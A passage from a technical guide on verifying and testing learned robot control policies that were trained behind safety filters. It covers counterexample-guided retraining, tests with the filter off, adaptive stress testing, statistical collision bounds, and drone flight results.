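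Yin and colleagues report no computed certificate for any benchmark. Their evidence comes from simulations of systems with two or four state variables, with 100 episodes per setting. In the cart-pole test with the strongest noise in the controller's commands, the system violated its constraints in 85% of steps without a filter, in 9.6% with an ordinary learned network as the filter, and in none with the learned program. A conventional predictive filter failed because its solver found no feasible plan. The theorem would not have covered this test because the cart's motion was nonlinear.

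The certificate applies to a filter that stays on, and it allows the task policy behind the filter to propose any action. It therefore proves nothing about that policy once the filter is removed. The same kind of proof might work for a student with the same structure, since its output would also solve a small quadratic program, but Yin and colleagues did not try this.

### Training on counterexamples

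A failed check can return a counterexample, a specific state where the network breaks the condition. Change the tiny policy above so that it no longer backs away past $h=0$:

$$s(h)=0.05+3\max(h,0).$$

The policy's residual is 0.05 m/s wherever $h\ge0$, so nothing would look wrong in a log of filtered runs. At $h=-0.075$ m, the filter requires a retreat at 0.225 m/s, but the policy still moves forward at 0.05 m/s. The residual is therefore 0.275 m/s, and the verifier returns this state. The danger is real because the agent moves from $h=0$ into the obstacle in 1.5 seconds.

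The designer can then query the filter in that state and nearby ones, add the labels to the training data, and retrain. The new weights change the policy everywhere, so the next check has to cover the whole region again.

Bastani and colleagues went through one such cycle by hand. A tree with 31 nodes played a simplified Pong perfectly in 50 test games, but the solver found that the paddle could oscillate and miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not make this mistake, so copying had introduced it. The researchers added one node with a safer action for those states, ran the check again and proved that the tree never loses. Each check took under 5 seconds.

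Li, Hu and colleagues automated the cycle for their critic. Training can most easily remove counterexamples by making the critic rate fewer actions as safe. After this training, the ordinary network's safe set had shrunk to 0.06 or less on every task, and the final verification then reduced it to nothing. Training a policy can similarly remove counterexamples by making it stand still, which satisfies the barrier condition everywhere inside the safe set. The designer should therefore keep the task reward in the training loss and track how many goals the policy reaches after each repair.

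Retraining cannot remove a counterexample in which an acceleration-controlled agent is already moving too fast to stop in time. The region must exclude such states, and the check must then prove that an agent following the policy never reaches them from inside the region.

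## Testing the policy with the filter switched off

The three-agent policy of Gadipudi and colleagues has 26 inputs per agent, far more than recent proofs have covered. A designer has to judge a policy of that size by testing it. The safety filter is still useful in these tests because it computes and logs a correction at every step, while the robot executes the policy's proposed action unchanged.

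*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) used runs of this kind as the baseline for a filter on simulated household tasks. In 107 pairs of episodes, letting the filter act made 33 unsafe episodes safe and no safe episode unsafe. Unlike two separate averages, paired episodes show which failures the filter would have prevented.

### The procedure

1. Fix the policy's weights. Use the action that the robot will execute after training, without exploration noise, and only the observations that it will have.
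2. Run the policy in simulation with the filter recording. At each step, log the proposed and corrected actions, the slack, and the barrier value and residual of every constraint.
3. Repeat each episode from the same start and with the same random disturbances, but let the filter act. If the robot collides in this run too, the fault may lie in the start or the filter.
4. Repeat both runs from harder starts, and then search for failures.
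5. Use the results to repair the policy or to choose between policies. Test the final choice on new random starts, and compute its collision bound from those episodes alone.
6. Move to hardware, at low speed first.

Step 5 needs new starts because selection makes a policy look safer than it is. A policy that collides in 3% of episodes has a 4.8% chance of getting through 100 episodes without a collision. With ten such policies, there is a 39% chance that at least one will.

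### What to report

The report should give the share of episodes with a collision, the frequency and size of the corrections the filter would have made, the worst residual, and task success. With one active distance constraint, the size of the correction equals the residual. The two differ at a corner, where two constraints are active. For example, if the limit is 0.3 m/s in both directions and the policy proposes (1.0, 1.0) m/s, each residual is 0.7 m/s but the size of the correction is 0.99 m/s.

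The frequency of corrections alone is a poor measure of danger. An agent that always moves 0.05 m/s too fast near an obstacle needs a correction at every step there but never uses up its safety margin. An agent that exceeds the limit by 0.25 m/s for 15 steps in a row can hit the obstacle, even though it needs corrections in only 1.5% of a 1,000-step episode.

For velocity-controlled agents, a running total of the residuals separates the two cases:

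$$m_{t+1}=(1-\alpha\Delta t)\,m_t+\Delta t\,\nu_t,\qquad m_0=0 .$$

$m$ is the discounted sum from the barrier bound, so an agent that starts in the safe set cannot collide while $m$ is below the margin. The largest $m$ in each episode therefore measures how much of the margin the policy used, even if there was no collision. With a gain of 3 and steps of 0.05 seconds, $m$ never exceeds 0.017 metres for the first agent but reaches 0.076 metres for the second, just over the margin of 0.075 metres. For acceleration-controlled agents, the lowest barrier value is a simpler measure.

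A test should report task success separately from safety. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), robot policies completed about 80% of their tasks whether the filter was on or off. With the filter off, the robot was in an unsafe state 56% of the time and broke a constraint in every run, so it completed no tasks safely.

### Why few corrections with the filter on prove little

Counting corrections while the filter acts takes no extra work and risks no collisions, but it can understate how often the policy would crash without the filter, because each correction changes what happens next. Suppose the filter corrects one step in each 1,000-step episode, for an intervention rate of 0.1%. If the agent is at $h=0$ and that correction removes more than 1.5 m/s towards a flat obstacle, the same step without the filter uses up the whole margin and causes a collision, so every unfiltered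 episode ends in a crash.

Small corrections can be just as misleading. A counter that ignores corrections below 0.1 m/s would read zero for the policy that moves 0.05 m/s too fast and never learned to back away past $h=0$, even though that policy hits the obstacle when the filter is off.

Gadipudi and colleagues recorded no collisions while training with the filter on. During training, they also tested the policies with the filter off. In these tests, the full-view policies for three agents and four obstacles at first collided in almost every episode. The collision rate fell below 20% within 50,000 steps for velocity control and 80,000 for acceleration control, and stayed near 5% over the last 100,000 steps.

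The share of filtered episodes with no corrections still applies when the filter is off, but completing a whole episode without a correction is a strict requirement. If corrections occur independently in 0.1% of steps, only 37% of 1,000-step episodes have none.

### Where to start the episodes

We can estimate how often the deployed robot will collide only from test episodes with ordinary starting states, sampled as they will occur in use. These episodes are an inefficient way to find faults, because the robot spends most of each one far from any obstacle.

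Starting episodes near the boundary tests the policy in states where it has to act. The designer can place the agent at $h$ between 0 and 0.1 m, heading for the obstacle, and also slightly past $h=0$, where a policy trained on filtered data may never have learned to retreat. With acceleration control, a collision is unavoidable from some of these starts, even under full braking. Those starts belong in a separate group because a collision there is not evidence about the policy's quality.

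Testing with disturbed dynamics shows how much of the margin is left for errors outside the policy. The form of the disturbance matters as much as its size. Yang and colleagues used random velocity noise scaled to 20% of the top speed, which would be 0.4 m/s for the agent in the running example. Noise drawn independently at each step mostly cancels, but a steady push of 0.4 m/s towards the obstacle would reduce $h$ to −0.133 m, well past the margin. The test should include both kinds of disturbance, along with delays and faulty distance readings.

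Larger teams and more obstacles create situations that did not occur in training. They also reveal differences between policies that look equal in the training scenes, as they did in the sixteen-agent tests by Gadipudi and colleagues.

### Searching for failures

Tests from random starting states can miss a failure that needs an unusual sequence of events. Falsification searches for such a sequence. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) defines it as showing that some starting state leads to a violation. One example is enough, so the search need not cover every state. Falsification also requires fewer assumptions about the network than a proof does, but failing to find a violation does not prove that the policy is safe.

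Adaptive stress testing, which Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied to aircraft collision avoidance, uses reinforcement learning for the search. The policy under test stays fixed, and a second learner controls the disturbances. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, give this learner the reward

$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{at a failure}\\ \log p(a) & \text{while the episode continues}\\ -A-B\,d & \text{if it ends without a failure.}\end{cases}$$

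Here $p(a)$ is the probability density of disturbance $a$, and $d$ measures how far the system was from failing. The constants $A$ and $B$ are very large, so the learner first finds a failure and then looks for a more likely one. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the densities, so the most likely sequence that ends in failure has the highest return. The simulator can be a black box, because it only has to load a state, advance one step, and report whether the episode has ended or failed. For a robot without its filter, the disturbances could be pushes or sensor errors, and $d$ could be based on the lowest barrier value.

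Julian and colleagues tested a network that steered a simulated aircraft along a taxiway using one camera image per second. In 400 random runs under four cloud conditions, the aircraft stayed within about 1 m of the centreline after 20 seconds. They then searched for changes to the images that would make the network fail. When each pixel could change by up to 2.7% of the brightness range, the search found no failure. At 2.8%, it found changes that sent the aircraft more than 10 m off the centreline in 26 steps, and at 4% this took only 11 steps. The 400 runs had accurately measured performance on ordinary images, but they did not test altered ones.

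A learned search for failures can also become less effective when the policy it tests changes. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a learner to steer two other ships towards a ship with a collision-avoidance system. It caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic cases. When they changed the system to turn to port instead of starboard, the same learner caused 19. After further training against both versions, it caused 55. A designer who retrains a policy and reruns an old search could mistake a similar fall in collisions for an improvement in safety, so the learner needs retraining too.

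These percentages don't measure collision rates in normal traffic, because the other ships were controlled to cause collisions. The search also missed some ways to cause them. In one case, a different learning algorithm found a collision that the main one had missed, although it found fewer collisions overall.

Some failures would happen whatever the robot did. Lee's differential version of the method looks for disturbances that make one system fail but not another. Running it on the same policy with the filter off and on would find failures that the filter prevents, which are the ones the filter's labels can help to fix. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) adds the scenarios it finds to the training set. For a distilled policy, the designer can also query the filter in the states leading up to each collision.

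### What zero collisions establish

If a policy collides with probability $p$ per episode, the chance of $n$ independent episodes without a collision is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{95}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n .$$

Gadipudi and colleagues tested three trained locally sensing policies per setting in six settings, running each policy for 100 episodes. All 1,800 episodes were collision-free. Because the episodes are grouped by policy and by setting, they support three different bounds.

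| Episodes | Upper 95% bound | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 0.17% | How often do these 18 policies collide, averaged over all six settings? |
| 300 | 1.0% | How often do the three policies for one setting collide, on average? |
| 100 | 3.0% | How often does one particular policy collide in its setting? |

An engineer who installs one policy on a robot needs the last figure. The pooled bound cannot replace it, because an average of 0.17% could come entirely from one policy that collides in 3% of its episodes while the other 17 never collide. Simulating more episodes would take little compute, and about 3,000 without a collision would lower the bound for a single policy to 0.1%.

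Testing a policy on more episodes does not show whether the next training run will also produce a safe policy. Each trained policy counts as only one observation of how reliable the training is. If three out of three policies are safe, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of training runs that produce an unsafe policy is still 63%.

Each episode lasts at most 50 seconds, so 1,800 of them cover at most 25 hours. With no collisions in 25 hours, the upper bound on the collision rate is 0.12 per hour, or about one collision every eight hours of such crossings.

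### Validating a copied controller with Hoeffding's inequality

A test can also measure how often a network stays close enough to the controller it copies. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) trained a network to copy a predictive controller designed to stay safe despite errors of up to $\eta$ in its commands. They then simulated the network from random starts. A trajectory passed if the network's command stayed within $\eta$ of the controller's at every step until the system reached a region where a simpler controller was known to be safe, so passing implied safety for all later time as well.

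Let $\tilde\mu$ be the share of $N$ trajectories that pass and $\mu$ the true probability of passing. Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\Pr\big(|\tilde\mu-\mu|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with confidence $1-\delta$,

$$\mu\;\ge\;\tilde\mu-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

For a simulated chemical reactor, 99.87% of 34,980 trajectories passed. With $\delta=0.01$, the square-root term is 0.0087. Subtracting it from the pass rate gives 99% confidence that at least 99% of random starts are safe. The complete procedure took about 500 hours on a four-core computer, even though the system has only two state variables.

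Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when failures are rare, because it allows for the largest variance any pass rate could have. An exact binomial calculation on the same data gives a lower bound of about 99.8%. For zero collisions in 1,800 episodes, the one-sided 95% Hoeffding upper bound on the collision rate is 2.9%, compared with 0.17% from the formula above. Hertneck and colleagues also add trajectories and check again whenever the bound falls short. Each extra check is another chance to pass by luck, so the designer should divide $\delta$ among all the planned checks.

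Benazet, Ricca and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool*, applied the method to a power tool that needs a new command every millisecond. Their predictive controller took 116 ms on average and the network 0.24 ms. The network stayed within 2% of the controller throughout 97.99% of 35,000 simulated trajectories, which gives a lower bound of 97.1% at 99% confidence. On the real tool, a spring angle that should have been 0.2 radians settled at about 0.16, which they attribute to a mismatch between the simulation and the hardware. The bound covers random starts in the simulator but not this kind of error.

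Later work replaces the statistical check with a deterministic one. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes a condition that combines the density of the training data with limits on how fast the controller and the network can change. This condition is similar to the grid method for verification.

### Eighteen drone flights

Gadipudi and colleagues flew their acceleration-controlled policies on Crazyflie quadrotors with no filter and no further training. The drones flew at a fixed height in a copy of the training arena scaled to 37.5% of its size, at half the original pace, which limited their top speed to 0.375 m/s along each axis. Motion capture measured their positions, and ten times a second a laptop computed each policy's action and sent the drone a new target position and velocity. The flights therefore tested the policies with real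 tracking errors but not with on-board sensing.

In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. The 95% interval for the contact rate is 0.1% to 27%. Even this range assumes that the flights were a random sample of the conditions of interest, but the researchers chose the layouts.

The only contact happened when three drones with local sensing flew through a tight row of obstacles, a layout tried only once. Two drones met in the central opening, and the policy's target positions converged until the drones touched. Comparing the targets with the measured positions shows that the fault was in the targets and not in the tracking, which was accurate to within 2.4 cm for 95% of the time in every flight.

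The number of successful flights also doesn't show how close the drones came to colliding. The training margin between two robots scales to 7.5 cm in the lab, but the drones are larger than the scaled-down discs, which reduces the margin to 5.8 cm. In the closest pass without contact, the drones' centres were 18 cm apart, slightly inside $h=0$, and propellers touch at 13 cm.

The obstacles were stacks of buckets with a radius of 16 cm, which the policy treated as discs with a radius of 30 cm. This padding kept every propeller at least 3 cm from the buckets. In four flights, a drone's disc overlapped one of the obstacle discs, which would count as a collision in simulation. If those flights count as failures, the interval for the obstacle collision rate is 6% to 48%. Three of the 18 flights used virtual obstacles, so no drone could have hit a bucket in them.

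Gadipudi and colleagues plan to monitor the residuals during operation and use them to decide where the policy needs more labels. Each robot can compute its own share of the residuals without communication, so this reduced form of the recording filter could keep running after deployment.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom in the unfiltered test | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The robot drives straight at obstacles but is safe with the filter on | Action aliasing left no signal about unsafe proposals | Imitate corrected actions or penalise the gap |
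| The residual is small for $h\ge0$ and large past the boundary | Filtered data contain no retreats | Label constructed states on both sides of $h=0$ |
| Small corrections at nearly every step near obstacles | Training stops at the edge of the safe set | Compute the gap to a slightly stricter set |
| Collisions only from starts near an obstacle's centre line | The network averages left and right swerves | Always pass on the same side, or output several candidate actions |
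| The robot stops short of its goal | The reference controller deadlocks, or the penalty is too large | Add a detour to the reference, lower the penalty, or give the reward more weight |
| Collisions appear only in larger teams | Training lacked crowded states, or the reward outweighs the labels | Add crowded states and raise the weight of the labels |
| Two robots converge in a gap | Each robot has to guess the other's plans, or training lacked tight gaps | Penalise each robot for breaking its half of the constraint, and add tight layouts |
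| Collisions appear only under disturbances | The margin is too small for the disturbance | Widen the margin and train with disturbances |
| The robot also collides with the filter on | The start allows no escape, or the filter's model is wrong | Separate out hopeless starts, and correct the filter before copying it again |
| The robot is safe in simulation but touches things on hardware | Body size, delay or tracking error uses up the margin | Compare commanded with measured motion, and enlarge the margin to match |
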